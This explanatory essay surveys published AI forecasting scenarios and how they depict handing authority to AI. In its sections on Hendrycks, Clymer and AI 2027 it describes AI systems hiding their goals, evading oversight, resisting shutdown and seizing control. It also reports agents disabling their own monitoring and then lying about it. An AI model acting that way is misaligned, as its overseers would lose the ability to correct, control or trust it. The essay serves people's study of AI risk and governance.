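# How published AI scenarios from 2023 to 2026 depict handing authority to AI

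## What these scenarios are and what handing authority to AI means in them

An AI scenario is a dated, step-by-step account of one possible future for artificial intelligence (AI). It starts from the present, or close to it, and works forward by months or years, describing what the AI systems can do, how companies and governments respond, and how it ends. Forecasters, researchers and government offices have published many scenarios since 2023. Many of these include a handoff, the point where people stop making certain decisions and AI systems make them instead. A handoff can happen by a formal act, such as a treaty, or by habit, when staff stop checking work that has always turned out fine.

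The decisions handed to AI fall mostly into three areas: research (which experiments to run, which AI to build next), the military (weapons and the networks that command them) and policy (what a government or the leadership of a powerful company does next).

### Four kinds of scenario

A forecast describes the path its authors think likely. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, in which Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) offered their "best guess" at how superhuman AI might arrive and said they aimed for predictive accuracy. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for human-level AI, but their median dates were later because they gave more than half the probability to the later years combined. Scott Alexander, one of the co-authors, suggested in *Introducing AI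 2027* (2025), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, that readers treat it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

A warning story shows how things could go wrong, but its author may not expect them to. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote an influential one, *What failure looks like* (2019). In the discussion under the post, Christiano wrote that in the median outcome, people solve the central technical problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. The story describes what happens if they don't.

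Other scenarios are written for planners, who want a set of contrasting futures against which officials can test a policy. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, describes five futures without assigning likelihoods. It leaves out any new action by the UK government so that departments can add their own. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, built the five storylines in *The future of AI* from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. From the 512 possible combinations of answers, it discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, then grouped the rest. It dropped one combination that it said was not unlikely, only less useful to policymakers. The share of futures that end badly in such a set therefore doesn't indicate how likely a bad outcome is.

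The last kind of scenario is a recommendation written as future history. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published *AI 2027*, released one in July 2026 called *AI 2040*, which it describes as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the United States and China delay the most powerful AI until 2040. Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario assumes an American government that makes only good choices, while everyone else follows their own interests. Objecting to such a document because real governments are less wise misses its point, but it is fair to object that the plan would fail even with a wise government.

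A single scenario can mix these kinds. *AI 2027* has a second, more hopeful ending, based on what would most likely leave humans in control, but says it doesn't recommend that ending.

### The basic AI terms

Developers train modern AI systems on enormous amounts of data rather than programming their behaviour line by line. A company can set the goals and rules it wants a system to follow and train the system on them, but, as the 2025 forecast stresses, it cannot look inside to confirm that the training worked and can only watch what the system does.

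Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals its makers intended. A misaligned system pursues other goals. This can be fairly mild, as when an AI flatters its users or produces work that looks good to a grader but isn't. In adversarial misalignment, which is worse, the AI knows that its goals differ from its makers' and secretly works against them.

Superintelligence means AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Most scenarios that include it reach it through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly become more capable by doing the research that improves AI. Forecasters measure this with a progress multiplier, the number of times faster AI research goes with AI than with humans alone. At a multiplier of 1.5, a week of research with AI achieves what humans alone would achieve in a week and a half. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider a multiplier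 of 100. If the cost of training a given model halves every year under human research, it would halve every 3.65 days at that multiplier. This pace would not last long, because if human researchers would have hit hard limits after five to ten more years, the AIs would hit the same limits within 18 to 37 days.

### Degrees of handoff

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale for operating undersea machines remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) by the user's role, which ranges from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. A coarser scale is enough for companies and states, provided it shows whether people can still say no to the AI.

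At the lowest degree of authority, AI gives advice. In *AI 2027*, an AI named Agent-3 suggests in June 2027 how its company should allocate resources and handle the government, and initial sceptics defer to it more as its short-term advice works out.

Next, AI acts after human approval. The same scenario's personal assistants of mid-2025 ask the customer to confirm a purchase.

In the next stage, AI makes the decisions and humans can veto them. By autumn 2027 in that story, a successor, Agent-4, has significant control over the company's daily operations, but a committee of company leaders and officials could still order a stop.

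At the highest degree, AI decides and nobody can overrule it. In the final phase of *AI 2040*, as Alexander describes it, human leaders still run day-to-day government, but an AI has final authority over nuclear missiles. If someone attempts a coup and orders a launch, the AI refuses. The leaders still control the budget but not the missiles, so the degree of authority handed to AI applies to each decision rather than to the society as a whole.

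Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability, and that a developer can make a very able agent consult its user before every action. If they are right, growing capability alone never forces a handoff. Consultation must also become too great a disadvantage, and in many of the scenarios competition with a rival makes it one.

### Formal and effective authority

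Formal authority is the right to approve or refuse a decision, while effective authority belongs to whoever actually determines the outcome. People can keep formal authority and lose effective authority without anyone noticing. Near the end of Christiano's essay, leaders of heavily automated states discover that they have "nominal authority" over their institutions but no control. Military commanders issue an order and the system ignores it.

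Approval can become meaningless well before that. Suppose an AI submits a thousand research plans and a manager signs all of them. If the manager would have signed any plan, the AI alone decided what the plans contained, and removing the signature step would have changed nothing. Authority has then passed to the AI, even if the manager is still formally in charge. The signatures don't prove this, since a careful manager who received a thousand good plans would also have signed them all. It depends on whether the manager would have recognised and refused a bad plan, which an organisation could test by slipping some in.

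People drift into automatic approval for ordinary reasons. Agent-3 produces so much text that they can monitor only a small fraction of it. And once reviewers can't follow the reasoning behind a proposal, they can either approve it and see how it turns out, or refuse and give up everything the AI can do that people don't understand. With a competitor two months behind, refusing seems to risk losing the lead. By September 2027 in the scenario, the staff oversee their AIs roughly as a board of directors oversees a company.

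A delegation is revocable if people could still take it back. Automatic approval usually starts out revocable, because the manager can begin reading again. It stops being revocable when nobody can tell that anything is wrong, when the organisation can no longer function without the AI, or when the AI can resist. Christiano emphasises dependence, arguing that past some point society could not recover if many automated systems failed together, and that reducing this dependence beforehand might be very expensive. In practice, then, taking authority back probably becomes increasingly expensive long before anyone loses the formal right to do it.

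### Alignment, competition and speed

How a fictional handoff turns out depends largely on assumptions about alignment, competition and speed. Alignment determines what the AI does with its authority. Competition explains why people grant that authority and hesitate to take it back. Speed determines how long they have to notice a mistake.

People hand over a great deal to AI in two of the Government Office for Science's futures, but the harms differ. In "Transformation Economy", AI takes over most tasks with no human step in between (humans are "out of the loop"). The systems are generally safe, and the damage is lost jobs and profits that flow abroad. In "Take-Off", progress is faster and the United States and China are in an arms race. Developers neglect safety, and AI systems with concealed goals end up with significant control over critical systems.

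People decide whether to hand authority to an AI based on whether they believe it is aligned, but what happens afterward depends on whether it actually is. They may trust an aligned system or a misaligned one. They may also distrust an aligned system and forgo its help. That mistake gets less attention in these stories, but it could still be harmful if a less careful rival goes ahead.

Testing can only partly establish whether an AI is what its developers believe it to be. In *AI 2027*, the company's test results for Agent-3 are equally consistent with three explanations: it has absorbed its rules, it will behave differently once circumstances change, or it is plotting and waiting to act. Most insiders settle on the first, more comfortable explanation.

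### Why a vivid story is not a probable one

If a story has six steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of the whole path is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. The story is nearly three times as likely to go wrong somewhere as to come true, even though each step is likely. Each step would need a chance of about 89% for the whole path to reach 50%, and real scenarios have far more than six steps.

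Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the 2025 forecast, agreed in an interview with Clara Collier, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), that each layer of speculation lowers the probability. Readers tend to assume the opposite. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* warns of the simulation heuristic, people's habit of rating easily imagined events as more likely, and says that writers are prone to it too. The narrative form makes this worse, because a writer cannot comfortably interrupt a story to say that the next event has a 38% chance. In a comment on Christiano's post, Wei Dai worried that one vivid story would stick in readers' minds as the main or only danger.

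The arithmetic counts against the exact path, but not necessarily against its outcome. If five mutually exclusive paths to the same loss of control each had a 6% chance, the loss of control would have a 30% chance. Christiano says that any precise vision of catastrophe is highly unlikely, but that things still go badly if training keeps producing influence-seeking systems that nobody can weed out. Refuting one step of a scenario therefore refutes its conclusion only if every path to that conclusion requires that step.

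A scenario can show whether the steps in a path are consistent with each other. While drafting *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project had the United States and China agree to pause development, then realised that much of the technology needed to verify compliance did not exist yet. The project added an earlier crash programme to build it. An abstract call for a treaty would have hidden that gap. Writing out the steps also makes the author ask whether each party would act that way given its interests, and shows which committee would make each decision, in which month and with what evidence. This detail doesn't make a plan good. The project compares it to the blueprint in a construction bid, which a client should demand but should not treat as enough reason to award the contract.

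### The forerunners of 2019 and 2021

Two earlier essays set the pattern for these scenarios. Christiano's has no dates. In its first half, society pursues what it can measure, such as profits or reported crime, until the measures no longer reflect what people cared about and human reasoning no longer guides events. In the second, training produces systems that seek influence and make themselves useful until some shock gives them reason to stop cooperating. Kokotajlo found such stories helpful but wanted dates and numbers, and tried to supply them in *What 2026 looks like* (2021). He wrote a history of 2022, took it as given, wrote 2023, and carried on without choosing an ending in advance. He expected reality to diverge from the story quickly, but it diverged less than he expected. When he reviewed the essay with Collier in 2026, his successes included the chip battle between the United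 States and China, models that reason by writing notes to themselves, and the arrival of AI assistants in 2026. The predicted flood of AI propaganda mostly failed to appear, new chip factories took longer than predicted, and useful agents did not come out of training on games such as Diplomacy. Kokotajlo was judging his own predictions, and he grants that some of them were too vague to score. The record is still impressive for something written more than a year before ChatGPT. But the story stops in 2026, before any company in it lets AI run its research, so we can learn a good deal from the record about forecasting the technology but very little about forecasting the handoff.

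## Stories from 2023 to early 2025: competition, habit and secret takeover

Five works published between March 2023 and February 2025 go further than Kokotajlo's 2021 story and describe the handoff of authority to AI itself. All five predict that competition will lead people to delegate more than they otherwise would. They differ on whether people lose control only if the AI has hidden aims or can also lose it through a long series of sensible decisions.

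### How a small delegation grows

Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) contains two short stories. In the hopeful one, a fictional laboratory called OpenMind discovers a simple algorithm for human-level intelligence and sells it cheaply enough that others have little reason to build their own. OpenMind's researchers happen to be trustworthy, so nearly every capable AI in the world is benevolent. Hendrycks, who works at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, considers this highly improbable and expects many developers to build many different AIs.

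The darker story has no villain and gives no dates. Companies first let AI write emails. People check the output carefully, but after months without a correction, the company drops the checks to save time. Once its AI has targeted advertisements well for a year by following detailed instructions, it is quicker to ask for a new campaign based on whatever worked before. The AI may need resources to carry out such an open-ended request, so the company gives it a bank account, control over other AIs and the power to hire and fire. Eventually AI makes the strategic decisions that chief executives and politicians make today. Firms and countries that hold back from delegating to AI fall behind their competitors.

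The year of good advertisements is evidence, but only about the AI's work on advertisements. If a company checks 1,000 randomly chosen pieces of work and finds no serious error, it can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.3%, using the standard rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of checks. That estimate holds for the same kind of work under the same conditions. Giving the AI power over a budget and staff changes those conditions, and so does ending the checks if the AI behaves differently when nobody is looking.

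Meanwhile, companies set their AIs different rules. One tells its AI never to break the law, while a less scrupulous competitor tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI may rarely break the law, but it can when doing so would help. It therefore tends to do better, and other firms copy it. AIs also last longer if they are awkward to switch off, and gain more freedom if they can talk their overseers into it. Once AIs design their own successors, people lose their influence over the next generation too. Hendrycks leaves the extent of the damage open but expects the process to do people more harm than good.

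### Testing the selection argument

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If he is right on both points, the most influential AIs will probably be selfish.

Hendrycks uses three conditions from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin to show that selection applies to AIs. Members of a population must differ (variation), later members must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some kinds must spread faster than others (differential fitness). Web browsers meet these conditions without having genes, since each version builds on the last, and Chrome spread while Internet Explorer died out. AIs also meet them easily, because developers reuse code, data and designs, and customers prefer some AIs to others.

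But these conditions establish only that selection is present. Its strength is a separate matter, and so is people's ability to outweigh it. Hendrycks cites an equation that George Price published in 1970 as the formal basis for the conditions, and it is useful here:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w · Δz) / w̄

Let z be 1 for a firm that lets AI decide and 0 for a firm that doesn't, and let w be the factor by which a firm grows in a year. A bar marks an average and E an expected value, with firms weighted by size. The left side is the yearly change in the share of the economy held by firms that let AI decide. The covariance term measures selection itself and is positive if those firms grow faster than the others. The remaining term accounts for firms that start or stop letting AI decide during the year.

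Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the economy delegates to AI and grows 10% a year while the other half stands still. The delegating share rises to 52.4% after one year and 72% after ten. With an advantage of only 1%, it reaches 52.5% after ten years. If the advantage is 10% but one in twenty delegating firms brings people back each year, perhaps after an accident or a lawsuit, the share falls towards 45% and stays there. Imitation could easily reverse this decline. If cautious firms copy successful delegators, as Hendrycks expects, delegation spreads faster than it would through growth alone. Hendrycks concludes that selection is assured and only its intensity is uncertain. That seems right, but whether people keep control depends on that intensity.

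Hendrycks points out that AIs could go through many generations in minutes, which is true of AIs that rewrite their own code. But the firms and states that choose how much to delegate change more slowly, through budgets, bankruptcies and wars.

The premise about selfishness depends heavily on how Hendrycks defines the word. He calls behaviour selfish if it helps an AI to spread at others' expense, whether or not the AI intends anything. An AI that does a job so well that it puts a person out of work has often behaved selfishly in this sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, even applies the term to an AI that helps people build smarter AIs which happen to be harder to interpret, since people then have less control. With a definition this broad, it is hard to deny that selection favours selfish AI. But Hendrycks also writes that selfish AIs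 will have no motivation to cooperate with humans, and this doesn't follow from the definition.

Hendrycks supports this claim by arguing that animals tend to cooperate with relatives and with others who can return the favour, and that people may one day have nothing to offer AIs and no kinship with them. These are good reasons to doubt that AIs would come to care about people on their own. They apply less to an AI trained to care, unless caring makes it so much less competitive that customers choose something else. So the argument depends on how much alignment reduces competitiveness, which Hendrycks doesn't estimate.

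The paper does contain some history. Engineers could read the rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. AlphaZero, a far stronger chess program, taught itself, and the large language models that followed have abilities that surprised their developers. At each step developers accepted less transparency in return for better performance. This trend is real, but the loss of transparency mattered little to users in the early steps. Nobody needed to know why a chess program moved its bishop, whereas a hospital or an air force might insist on an explanation.

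### Can law and customers reward restraint?

Courts, insurers and buyers could make reckless delegation expensive. If a bank's AI defrauds people, the bank may have to compensate them. Buyers may also prefer systems they can audit. In Price's equation, large enough fines and lost sales would make the covariance negative, and selection would favour the careful firms.

Hendrycks grants that some economic incentives favour safety, but argues that the desire for performance outweighs them. The paper's better reply is that penalties favour those who avoid getting caught. Volkswagen, for example, installed software that cut its cars' emissions only during official tests. Human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without getting rid of it, because many aggressive people behave well when punishment is likely. An AI that compares the expected fine with the expected profit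 would do the same.

Aviation supports the objection. Hendrycks reports that deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95% in twenty years, credits strict oversight, and wants comparable rules for AI. Competing airlines evidently can operate safely if a regulator forces them to. But a crash is public, and investigators can usually establish the cause, whereas nobody opens an inquiry when a board gradually stops reading its AI's proposals. Liability will probably do a lot to prevent harms with a date and a victim, but much less to prevent a slow transfer of authority, and it does nothing between states at war.

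### Automated war and an automated economy

In a wartime example from Hendrycks, leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they give their weapons more autonomy. If they refuse while the enemy goes ahead, they are certain to lose the war. Hendrycks thinks rational leaders may accept the 10% risk, even though losing control could kill everyone.

Whether leaders should delegate depends on how much worse than defeat they consider a loss of control. If delegating carries a 10% chance of a loss of control that ends in extinction, and otherwise wins the war, a leader who thinks extinction is more than ten times as bad as defeat should refuse. Most people would presumably think so if asked calmly, but leaders at war often treat defeat as the end of everything, which makes it seem almost as bad as extinction. They also face some of the risk even if they refuse, because the enemy may delegate.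 If both sides delegate and their 10% risks are independent, there is a 19% chance that at least one loses control, and neither side has gained an advantage.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside wrote a short story about such a race. Officers ask AI for advice and find that its plans are better than theirs. Then a new military technology shortens the warning before an attack. Commanders have insisted for years on keeping a human in the loop, but they don't trust their adversaries to hold back, so they reluctantly let AI control retaliation. A system mistakenly detects an attack and fires, and the other side's systems respond. The war is over before anyone works out how it started, and both sides have suffered terrible damage.

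The AI starts this war because it malfunctions, not because it has secret goals, and the commanders have already removed the delay in which someone might have caught the mistake. Until that day, the commanders could formally have revoked the delegation, but a country that did so alone would have been more exposed to a surprise attack. They would have preferred a world in which everyone automated less.

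In the companion story, about an autonomous economy, delegation again starts with emails and spreads to whole departments. As AIs deal increasingly with other AIs, business moves faster than people can follow, which makes it sensible to delegate still more. A firm that insists on human decisions is at a greater disadvantage every year. People stop acquiring skills they no longer need and eventually cannot govern themselves. Some come to believe that AIs deserve rights, which makes switching them off even harder. Meanwhile, selection has favoured AIs that are deceptive and preserve themselves, and when these start to do harm, nobody can stop them. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues from January 2025, later argued at greater length, and without relying on selfish AIs, that people could lose control gradually.

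### Automated researchers and a government project

Rivalry between states is also central to a monograph by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who recommends much of the buildup he describes. He published the 165-page work online in June 2024 (Fortune, 2025). Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people. By that September he had founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches human intelligence, according to his profile at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024). He therefore had a financial interest in the subject of his forecast.

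In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner begins by extending two trends. The computing power behind leading models grows by about half an order of magnitude (roughly 3.2 times) a year, and algorithms improve about as fast. Together they multiply effective computing power by ten each year, or by 10,000 in four years, not counting gains from what he calls unhobbling, such as letting a chatbot use tools. He compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, four years later, to a smart high-schooler. Another such jump makes AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Hundreds of millions of AI copies could then take over AI research and fit ten years of algorithmic progress into one year or less, a progress multiplier of at least ten.

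In Aschenbrenner's essay, AI takes over research from people inside the laboratories, and the state takes over from the companies. He expects some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 because he thinks no startup can handle superintelligence. The pressure comes from China, and he presents the free world's survival as at stake. He calls the alignment of superhuman AI unsolved but solvable, and warns that things could easily go wrong during a rapid intelligence explosion. The essay leaves the outcome open, with the endgame under way in a secure government facility.

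A government project would settle who has formal authority over the next step, but not who has effective authority. If progress were ten times faster, officials who met once a month would have ten months' worth of ordinary progress to review at every meeting, most of it in plans written by AIs. They couldn't read those plans any faster than company executives could. The project would end the race between American companies, but the race with China, which Aschenbrenner treats as the decisive one, would continue with the government's full backing.

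By December 2026 no such project had replaced the companies, though the predicted date has not yet arrived. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model and presented it as the company's own decision. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds Aschenbrenner's essay more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, and lists looser export controls as one of the departures from the security response Aschenbrenner expected.

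Aschenbrenner wrote that American laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, in a passage that Axios quoted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). The 24 months ended in June 2026. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?", put the best Chinese model with downloadable weights about three months behind the best public closed models. Theft, imitation and good independent research could each produce a gap that small, so it doesn't tell us whether Aschenbrenner was right.

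### A company that cannot check its AI

Aschenbrenner's plan works only if people can control the automated researchers. In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years*, Joshua Clymer (2025), a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, imagines a company that cannot control its own. The story starts in early 2025 with models that can operate a computer. Through cycles in which AI improves AI, the company trains U3, a vastly more powerful system that rapidly automates the company's research and development.

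Some people worry about U3's alignment, and nobody can follow its internal reasoning. The company largely ignores these worries because commercial and geopolitical competition is intense. U3 has developed its own goals and only pretends to cooperate, a case of adversarial misalignment. After becoming superintelligent, it secretly gains control of the company's infrastructure. It then provokes a war between the United States and China and releases engineered pathogens. The few survivors live in confinement under its rule.

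The company delegated research to U3, but nobody gave it any further authority, and it took the rest itself. The managers' last real chance to refuse came while they still had computers and monitoring tools that U3 did not control. After that, they could still order a shutdown, but they would have to rely on machines U3 controlled to carry it out and report whether it had worked. Little would have seemed to change for the managers when they lost effective authority.

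The plot requires that training gives U3 the wrong goals, that U3 conceals them and that every check misses them. Hendrycks had already criticised this type of account for relying on training flaws or random failures, which he considers more fragile than selection. The criticism has some merit, since a company might not make the mistake. But the mechanism is still dangerous because a secret takeover could happen after a single failure at the leading company, while selection has to work across a whole economy.

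Clymer's two-year timeline ends in early 2027. By December 2026, AI was operating computers and doing a growing share of AI research, but nothing like the takeover had happened. In October 2026, OpenAI described two smaller incidents in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done it ("OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring", ABC News, October 2026). OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. The behaviour resembles a step in Clymer's plot, but there is no evidence of a plan behind it.

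### Obedient AI and people without leverage

In the same month as Clymer's story, Rudolf Laine (2025), in *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*, described a slower path on which alignment largely succeeds. By 2027, researchers can train a model to accept later changes to its goals. They demonstrate this on an AI so determined to write a sad novel that it hacks through simulated security to undo cheerful edits. They adjust its internals, and it becomes equally determined to write a happy one. Researchers first run the strongest new model under strict limits, then loosen the controls as it seems safe and commercial pressure grows.

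Office work changes first. By the late 2020s, a typical worker spends a few hours attending a team meeting, checking on the AIs, and signing off on decisions that a contract or law requires a human to approve. In 2028 the European Union makes human involvement compulsory in many company and government tasks. Some supporters of a similar American bill admit that people would only rubber-stamp the AI's output. They see the bill as a way to give people an income without calling it welfare. Scott Alexander, in a note quoted in the Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *L Rudolf L*, found this jobs scheme the most interesting part of the scenario.

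The human-oversight rules keep people formally in charge but give them little real control. In the early 2030s companies tell governments, off the record, that people aren't really in the loop. Firms look for ways around the rules because they compete with fully automated rivals, some of which move to countries with looser laws. Governments often use AIs to check that firms comply. Ownership also becomes mostly formal. Under an American law of 2033, a man in Arizona can borrow money, buy ten plumbing robots and become a small-business owner, while the robots do the plumbing and AI does the planning and accounts.

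Robots do the work of about a billion people in 2035 and of 4.5 trillion in 2040, or roughly 500 workers for every person alive. States no longer need their citizens as workers, taxpayers or soldiers. Laine calls this the intelligence curse, by analogy with the resource curse, in which rulers who live off oil have little reason to invest in their people. Some dictators let much of their population starve, or worse. American and Chinese leaders behave better, largely because of how they see themselves. In the discussion under the story, Laine attributes this more to the American elite's sense of being freedom-loving and the Chinese elite's attachment to their civilisation than to a few well-meaning people in government. The public's safety then depends on how its rulers see themselves, and it has few means of holding them to that.

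People in this scenario could have more than ever and still be unable to change a decision. Laine suggests that governments will struggle to spend more than 1% of their resources on humans. Manufacturing output in 2040 is more than a thousand times its 2025 level, and if public resources grew in proportion, that 1% would be ten times everything governments had in 2025.

By 2040 AIs make nearly all decisions, though some are nominally advisers. The humans who own the assets no longer understand the process, but their wealth is rising, so they have no reason to stop it. Each AI still does as its owner asks. But some instructions lead to more power than others, and eventually the outcome depends on "what propagates fastest". This is Hendrycks's selection argument, except that the AIs are not selfish. Competition instead selects among owners and their instructions, and an owner who declines to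 compete becomes irrelevant even if their AI is loyal.

One reader asked why people would need to understand the world if their AIs were fully helpful. An aligned AI could presumably warn its owner about this trap. Laine's story suggests that the warning wouldn't help much, because a single owner who heeded it would fall behind. Another reader argued that preserving one's values takes only a tiny share of an AI economy's resources, and that digital copying can be accurate enough to prevent drift. Laine answered that more intelligence also makes competition tighter and leaves less slack, but accepted that a permanent lock-in of values was plausible too. The second reader's argument is strong for people who own AIs but much weaker for the majority in the story, who own almost nothing and whose values nobody has a commercial reason to preserve.

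Readers also attacked the assumptions about alignment and speed that make the story peaceful and slow. One warned that models would soon recognise researchers' alignment tests, so good results would prove little. Another expected superintelligence within a year of the point that Laine's characters reach in 2027 or 2028. Laine replied that AI researchers would still have to wait for expensive experiments, and that by then a lack of intelligence would be holding back almost nothing. If either reader is right, the world might never reach the 2030s that Laine describes, and Clymer's story becomes more relevant.

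Laine's forecasts for 2025 and 2026 have done fairly well on capabilities:

- Laine had Google DeepMind solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems, almost entirely with AI. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem".
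- Laine expected the AI of late 2026 to impress people and still fall short of replacing an office worker outright. Claude Fable 5.2 did at least as well as a human professional on 41.3% of the paid freelance projects in a test called the Remote Labor Index, according to Anthropic (November 2026), in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2".
- Models' written reasoning was to become less readable over 2026 and 2027. The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026), in "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor", reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning at all.

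Politics was harder to predict. Laine's scenario had the Trump administration tighten chip export controls in 2025. Dubach counts the actual loosening of those controls against Aschenbrenner's predictions, and it contradicts Laine's as well.

### Gradual loss and secret takeover

Hendrycks contrasted these two kinds of story in 2023, in an appendix to the selection paper. On one view, a single AI in the top laboratory intends to disempower humanity and suddenly does so. On the view Hendrycks prefers, many AIs and organisations erode human control, with or without intent. The two views call for different remedies. With a perfect test for hidden goals, Clymer's company would discover U3's goals and could shut it down in time. The test would change little in Laine's world, where the AIs already follow instructions and the false alarm would still start the automated war. An enforceable agreement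 among all the rivals would let commanders put people back in charge of retaliation and let firms keep human managers without going bankrupt. It would also give Clymer's company more time to investigate, but wouldn't by itself show the company what to look for.

Gradual loss of authority and concealed takeover also have different warning signs. An organisation can measure gradual loss by counting how often people overturn an AI's decisions, or by running a department without AI for a week. Each step is visible, but people overlook the total because each step has a good reason and nobody is responsible for adding them up. In a concealed takeover, measurements stay reassuring until the end because behaving well gains the AI more trust.

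Gradual delegation and secret takeover can happen in the same organisation, and the first makes the second easier. U3's takeover in Clymer's story depends on a company that has already let AI do its research and grown used to ignoring doubts. The habits in Hendrycks's advertising example, where people stop checking because nothing has gone wrong, would produce such a company even if everyone in it acted reasonably. Selection may then add to the danger, because an overseer who has stopped looking closely can't tell a deceptive AI from an honest one and will copy whichever performs better. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published two months after Clymer's and Laine's stories appeared, combines delegation and takeover in a company that lets an AI run its research before it knows the AI's goals.

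## AI 2027: a company lets AI run its research

*AI 2027* centres on OpenBrain, a fictional company invented to avoid singling out a real developer. Its competitors are three to nine months behind, and its main Chinese rival, DeepCent, is also fictional. No one at OpenBrain formally decides to put an AI in charge, but in less than two years the company goes from using AI as a coding assistant to depending on an AI that its own safety researchers suspect of working against them.

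### How the forecast came about

The AI Futures Project published the scenario in April 2025 with five named authors. Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, supplied the overall vision. Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster, wrote the first draft in early 2024, and Thomas Larsen, a former AI safety researcher, joined around mid-2024. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, forecast computing power and security. Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, Lifland recalled in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The group also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play companies and governments in a crisis, and took comments from more than 100 people.

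The stated aim of AI 2027 was prediction, but a writer who always chose the most likely outcome would leave out unlikely events that may well happen eventually. Lifland gave the example of something extraordinary with a 3% chance of happening each month, which has about a 52% chance of happening at least once over two years. The team therefore tried to get the main points right (the dates, the alignment of the AIs, the role of government) and accepted that many details would be wrong. Lifland thinks they probably still included too few strange events.

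The team's median dates for human-level AI ranged from 2028 to 2035, all later than the story's, according to the notes to *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, as Alexander explained on Astral Codex Ten. The team kept the story in 2027 partly because moving everything would have been a lot of work. The AI Futures Project's revised *AI Futures Model* (2025) later put the full automation of coding about three to five years further off.

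AI 2027 also assumes a single dominant company, a premise that soon looked outdated. OpenAI seemed to be ahead in early 2024, and the scenario projected that lead forward. Lifland now expects a closer race and told AXRP that this could change the story for better or worse. Several companies at the same level could act as a check on each other. They would also probably have less time to keep a powerful model secret than OpenBrain, which has months in which hardly anyone outside knows what its best AI can do. But they would be racing each other as well as China.

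### From assistant to workforce

OpenBrain builds its AIs to be good at AI research above all, because each advance then helps to produce the next. The progress multiplier, m, measures how much the AIs speed up algorithmic progress. If the company stopped using AI for research, it would lose roughly 1 − 1/m of its algorithmic progress. The last column below applies this formula to the scenario's figures.

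| Date | System | Copies | Multiplier | What people still do | Progress lost without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | not stated | 1.5 | Break work into small tasks and manage it closely | 33% |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | thousands | 3 | Manage teams of AIs and choose the experiments | 67% |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 200,000 | 4 | Supply most of the judgement about what to study | 75% |
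| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 250,000 | 10 | Give high-level feedback and try to keep up | 90% |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 300,000 | 50 | Barely follow the work | 98% |

Agent-2 designs and carries out experiments almost as well as the best human engineers. It is weaker at "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth running, where it matches a scientist at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's staff, so people still set the direction. OpenBrain keeps the model to itself, and only about 200 employees, 50 government officials and some Chinese spies have full knowledge of it. Ten of those employees work on alignment.

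In February 2027 China steals Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The Chinese government has already begun merging its AI companies' research into a collective led by DeepCent, but China has only about an eighth of the world's AI computing power and needs a better model. The American president orders cyberattacks in retaliation, which do little damage. From then on, DeepCent is close enough behind OpenBrain that any delay seems to put OpenBrain's lead at risk.

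Agent-3 follows in March. Part of the improvement comes from a loop in which a model spends far more computing power than usual on a problem, OpenBrain keeps the best answers, and a new model learns to produce answers of that quality directly. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up thirtyfold, but research goes only four times faster.

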